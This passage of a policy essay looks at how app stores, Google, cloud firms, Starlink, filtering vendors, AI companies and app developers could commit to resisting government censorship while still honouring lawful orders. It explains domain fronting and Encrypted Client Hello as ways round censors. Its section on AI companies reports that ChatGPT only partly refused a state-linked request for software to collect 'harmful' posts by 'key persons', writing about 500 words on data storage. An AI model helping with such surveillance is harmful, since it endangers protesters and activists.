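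An app store could publish each removal order it receives, with the app's name, the agency that issued the order, the law cited and the date. GitHub already does this, and in July 2026 it notified Bitchat's developers before deciding on India's demand. Publishing an order wouldn't keep the app in the store, but users would know to look for it elsewhere and lawyers would have something to challenge.

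Advance notice to developers could achieve more. Apple already writes to them, but a useful notice would include the government's order and leave time to go to court before the app is removed. Even a short delay matters during a protest. At the rate Indians were downloading Bitchat in late July 2026, each extra day would have put it on about 9,000 more phones.

It is doubtful that Apple would keep such a promise under threat. Writing about AirDrop, Daring Fireball argued that Apple can only comply or leave the Chinese market, where it also has its largest manufacturing base. That argument is weaker in Russia, where Apple stopped selling its products in 2022 but still removed 1,213 apps in 2025. The argument also leaves out the option of obeying an order and publishing it. Google has apparently been slower to comply. When Apple hid more than two dozen VPN apps in March 2026, similar ones were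 still on Google Play, according to www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026). That doesn't show how many of the 801 demands Google refused.

A state can replace Google's store more easily than Apple's. Russia has a domestic Android store, RuStore, and Chinese phone makers run their own. Apple controls what iPhone owners can install through its software, so a government that drove Apple out would leave its own officials and bankers without app updates. That control gives Apple some bargaining power, but it also makes Apple's removal of an app unusually effective.

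### Installing apps from outside the store

Apple could give up some of that control. Since March 2024, European Union law has required it to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, so keeping them out elsewhere is Apple's choice. Even in the EU, iPhones install only apps that Apple has approved, so a government could still order Apple to block one.

Android has always let people install apps from a website or a friend's phone, which is called sideloading. Since 30 September 2026, Google has required apps from seven participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from developers who have verified their identity with the company. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, the rule will go worldwide in January 2027, starting with the same stores and extending over several months to every source, including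 sideloaded files.

Google presents this as protection against scammers who talk victims into installing malicious apps. In the blog post *Android developer verification*, it has also promised to keep "the choice to install apps from any source". Users can still do this through what Google calls an advanced flow. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the owner turns on a setting meant for developers, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The phone then accepts unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Installing from a computer with the developer tool ADB involves no wait.

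A day's wait probably frustrates scammers, who rely on urgency, but it also holds up protesters, who are often in a hurry. Under the new rule, someone who joined the Delhi protest on the morning of 23 July and received an unregistered mesh app from a friend couldn't have installed it until the next day. Anyone who had already completed the advanced flow could have installed it immediately.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the policy, overstates the problem when it warns that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", given the advanced flow. Its objection to identity checks is stronger, since a developer in Tehran may not want any company to hold a copy of their government ID. Google offers students and hobbyists an account that needs no ID, but limits it to 50 devices, which is enough for a group of friends but not for a crowd. Registration also gives governments more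 than the option of asking Google to remove an app from its store. They could ask it to cancel the developer's registration, which would obstruct copies from everywhere else as well.

Google could make stronger commitments than it has announced. It could promise never to cancel a registration because a government objects to an app's lawful purpose, and to publish any order to do so. It could also waive the 24-hour wait for open-source apps that independent reviewers have checked.

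### Cloud companies and borrowed names

Until 2018, circumvention tools could disguise their traffic through large cloud companies, using a technique called domain fronting. When a phone connects to a website, it normally sends the site's name twice, first in an opening TLS message that a censor can read and then in the encrypted request that follows. With domain fronting, the app puts a popular site's name in the readable message and the blocked service's name in the encrypted request. If both are customers of the same cloud company, its servers decrypt the request and use the second name to route the traffic to the blocked service.

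The censor sees only a visit to the popular site, so to stop the hidden traffic it has to block that site or the whole cloud company. Tor's meek relied on this method, as did Signal in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Google ended domain fronting in April 2018. It said fronting had never been a supported feature, had worked only because of a quirk in its software, and had stopped working after a planned update. Amazon announced a ban later that month and threatened to suspend Signal's account. Under Amazon's rules, customers can't use someone else's site name without permission. Amazon also said that malware uses the same technique to get past security filters.

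Both decisions came in the month that Roskomnadzor blocked millions of Google and Amazon addresses to stop Telegram, so many people suspected that the companies had given in. Tor's developers noticed Google's change on 13 April, three days before the mass blocking began, so it can't have been a reaction to the blocking itself. Amazon's ban came afterwards, but the timing alone doesn't show why Amazon imposed it.

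Amazon's objection about permission is reasonable, because a shop whose domain Signal borrowed could have been blocked in Egypt without having agreed to the risk. A cloud company could meet the objection by letting customers volunteer their domains as fronts. This would work only if the volunteers included sites that a government would be unwilling to block, and those businesses would risk the most by volunteering. No large cloud company appears to offer such a scheme.

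Encrypted Client Hello is a TLS extension that hides the name of the site a user is visiting. Suppose a cloud company hosts 1,000 sites behind the same addresses, and one of them publishes protest videos. A censor who can read the site's name can block that site alone, but if every connection to the company shows the same generic name, the censor has to block all 1,000 sites or none.

Two weaknesses limit the damage this threatens. First, the phone uses the domain name system to get the key it needs to hide the name, so a censor who tampers with the reply can make the phone send the name unencrypted. Second, blocking the extension disrupts little while few connections depend on it. At the American provider studied for CenShaper, blocking it would have broken at most about one in 500 connections that used a newer version of TLS. China blocked an earlier version of the extension in 2020, and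 Russia began blocking Cloudflare's implementation in November 2024.

Cloud companies could make Encrypted Client Hello, the extension that hides which site a user is visiting, more disruptive to block by switching it on for all their customers on the same day, including banks and airlines. Cloudflare has gone furthest, by turning it on by default for many of its sites. A government could still threaten the company's local staff, or spend years moving essential services to domestic hosts, as Russia has done. Hiding site names also doesn't help at all if the government uses an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved sites.

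### Satellite service on one owner's terms

Starlink was Iran's main link to the outside world in January 2026, although the government had banned it. SpaceX therefore passed the legal test there, which was easier because it had no offices or licence in Iran for the government to threaten. But SpaceX doesn't seem to have formally promised to serve people during shutdowns. The nearest thing is a remark by its owner, Elon Musk, who replied "The beams are on" when asked in June 2025 to connect Iranians.

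An owner who gives people access to a network can also withdraw it. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. That was a military decision, but it shows that Musk himself makes such choices. The Chinese government could put pressure on him by threatening Tesla's Shanghai factory, since he owns a large part of the company.

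A better commitment would state in writing when the company will cut service, require it to publish each decision with a reason, and send disputed cases to an outside panel. It should also cover user data, since a list of terminals and their locations would endanger Iranian owners more than jamming does.

Newer satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones, so users need no dish that police could find. The satellite acts as a mobile mast in orbit, using frequencies that phones already support. It shares its capacity across a wide area, so it suits text messages better than video. In most countries a local mobile operator holds the right to use those frequencies, so the satellite company partners with that operator. A government that can order the operator to switch off its masts can also order it to switch off the satellite link.

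SpaceX or a rival could serve phones by satellite without a local partner, but that would break national radio rules and might interfere with ordinary calls. The companies could instead ask regulators to agree in advance on an emergency text service that stays up during a shutdown. Governments that order shutdowns would rather nobody provided such a service, so they have little reason to agree, though some might accept it for earthquakes and floods. Protesters need an alternative if one company stops serving them, and several competing networks would protect them better than one owner's promise.

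### Filtering vendors after sanctions

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment that Egypt used to block news sites and target activists. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies. Access Now had pressed for such measures for years, and also names Belarus and Russia as customers.

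In September 2024, Sandvine said it would withdraw from 56 countries. By October it had left 32 that it classed as non-democratic and planned to leave the other 24 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It also set up an ethics committee to vet sales, promised to monitor misuse where it still did business, and set aside part of its profits to protect human rights. The US Commerce Department cited these reforms when it removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October (BIS, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024).

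Sandvine is the clearest example here of legal pressure leading a company to make a commitment instead of breaking one. The sanction worked because Sandvine needed American suppliers and goodwill. But the company wouldn't give reporters a full list of the countries it was leaving, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following US sanctions*, so outsiders couldn't check most of the withdrawal. Access Now complained in *Proceed with caution* that the delisting came only eight months after the listing and about a month after a press release. A regulator that lifts its penalty so early has little leverage to enforce the rest of the promise.

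The company, since renamed AppLogic Networks, had until 31 December 2025 to leave Egypt, the country whose case prompted the sanction and the one with the latest deadline. In February 2026, press freedom and rights groups were still asking it for details of the withdrawal and for redress for people its products had harmed, according to CPJ (2026). A promise to withdraw needs an outside inspector to confirm that the company has ended support and disabled the equipment, because a filter may keep working after its maker has left the country.

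States can also replace the vendor, as Pakistan did when it switched to Geedge. American export controls can make a Chinese vendor's parts more expensive, but they can't stop it from selling equipment built in China. Controls are also hard to apply to all DPI equipment, because telecom operators everywhere use it for ordinary jobs such as managing congestion. They still cause delays and raise costs, and may have more effect on governments without close ties to China or Russia.

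### What AI companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". It also bans tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent, and building tools to do so. The policy allows content moderation, but its wording doesn't settle whether that includes a platform screening posts to meet a government's takedown deadline. Anthropic can agree on different terms with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

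OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's models to interfere with people's human rights or to monitor and profile individuals' private information without authorisation. Police, intelligence and national security work needs OpenAI's approval. The policies don't mention censorship by name. A ministry that used a model to pick out posts for deletion would probably break the human rights rule, but a specific ban on censorship would leave less room for dispute.

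OpenAI has enforced its rules and published some of the results. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to the material, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used the tool.

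Later cases are similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give warning when Uyghurs classed as high-risk travelled. Accounts banned in 2026 asked for risk assessments of protests and crowd movements in Shanghai, and for a design for software to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT only partly refused the software request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that it wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it.

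The first of these cases also shows how little a ban can stop, because the monitoring tool didn't run on OpenAI's models. Its code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which means that anyone can download its trained values and run it. Compressed to four bits each, the model's eight billion values take up about four gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. When people run the model on their own computer, Meta has no account to close and no record of what they ask. A licence can forbid surveillance, but to enforce it Meta would have to learn of the breach and then sue a foreign security service.

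In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Other reports by this user described security staff running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, and claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province.

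An AI company's rules can deny a state the company's newest models and make surveillance somewhat less convenient, but they can't stop the state from using a model it already has to read posts. The best open-weight models are only months behind the newest ones. OpenAI's bans have been more useful as a source of evidence, because they exposed plans that nobody outside the security services would otherwise have seen. That evidence covers only officials who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI itself calls it a limited snapshot.

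Anthropic's rules have also come under pressure in the United States. Agencies including the FBI and the immigration service resented its limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, links a US Defense Department designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain concern to the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's policy still bans picking out content for governments to censor.

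### Promises from developers

Developers of protest apps can commit to independent security audits. One audit isn't enough, since researchers broke the Bridgefy app again after it adopted Signal's encryption. Developers could pay for a review before each major release and publish every serious finding and the date they fixed it. Small projects would need donors to cover the cost.

An audit of an app's source code doesn't protect a user who installs an altered copy. Reproducible builds make such copies detectable. Two people who compile the same code normally get slightly different files, because the files include details such as the time of compilation. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone gets an identical file with an identical fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If volunteers in three countries publish the same fingerprint and a copy from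 a mirror site has a different one, somebody has changed that copy. Tor Browser and Signal's Android app already support reproducible builds. They are harder to verify on iPhones, because Apple repackages apps before delivering them.

Few people in a crowd will compare fingerprints by hand. An app that can send itself from phone to phone could make the comparison for them, but the first copy still has to come from someone trustworthy. After that, Android rejects any update that isn't signed with the same developer's key. Developers who want offline sharing to keep working in 2027 also need to decide now whether to register with Google.

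Secure defaults matter most for people who install an app on the morning of a protest and never open its settings. By default, the app should encrypt private messages, collect no phone number, delete old messages, and keep its contact list unreadable on a seized phone. Each of these defaults has a drawback. For example, deleting messages after an hour protects the phone owner's friends, but may also destroy evidence of a beating.

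Developers have no market to lose, but police can arrest them. A project can prepare for this by requiring maintainers in two countries to reproduce each release before publication, so that a government can't add a back door by threatening one of them. This safeguard can't prevent a state from distributing a fake app under the same name.

### Making room for lawful limits

Some government demands are justified. People use messaging apps to organise lynchings, and a court may have good reason to order the removal of a post that calls for one. In most democracies, police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's phone calls, and officers reasonably ask why they should lose that access when the same conversation moves to an app. A company that promised to refuse every order would protect the organiser of a mob as well as the student filming it, and few governments would let it operate for long.

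A company could commit to a procedure for handling removal orders. It would act on an order that comes from an authorised body, cites a law, and identifies a particular message, account or channel. It would limit the removal to that item and that country, tell the person affected, and publish the order once a judge agreed that publication wouldn't endanger anyone. In an emergency it could remove the item first, but would restore it after, say, 72 hours unless a court had confirmed the order.

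India's notice to GitHub would have failed this test because it was based on Bitchat's design rather than any particular message. Sinha cites a warning from the Indian news site MediaNama that the same reasoning would apply to any decentralised network. HKmap.live is a harder case. Apple could have asked the app's developers to remove pins that followed individual officers, or delay them by a few minutes, while keeping the tear gas warnings. That might not have satisfied Beijing, but it would have dealt with the danger Cook described.

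In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, without ending service across the country. SpaceX could use the same capability to cut off a protest camp, which is why the written criteria and published reasons for shutoffs matter.

Compromise is hardest on interception. A company that receives a valid warrant can hand over the records it holds, but not the contents of end-to-end encrypted messages unless it weakens the encryption. If it built a weakness for a judge in Delhi, anyone who stole or copied the means of using it could exploit it too. Police can still search a suspect's phone or question witnesses, but they may have few other options with a mesh app, which may leave no company records.
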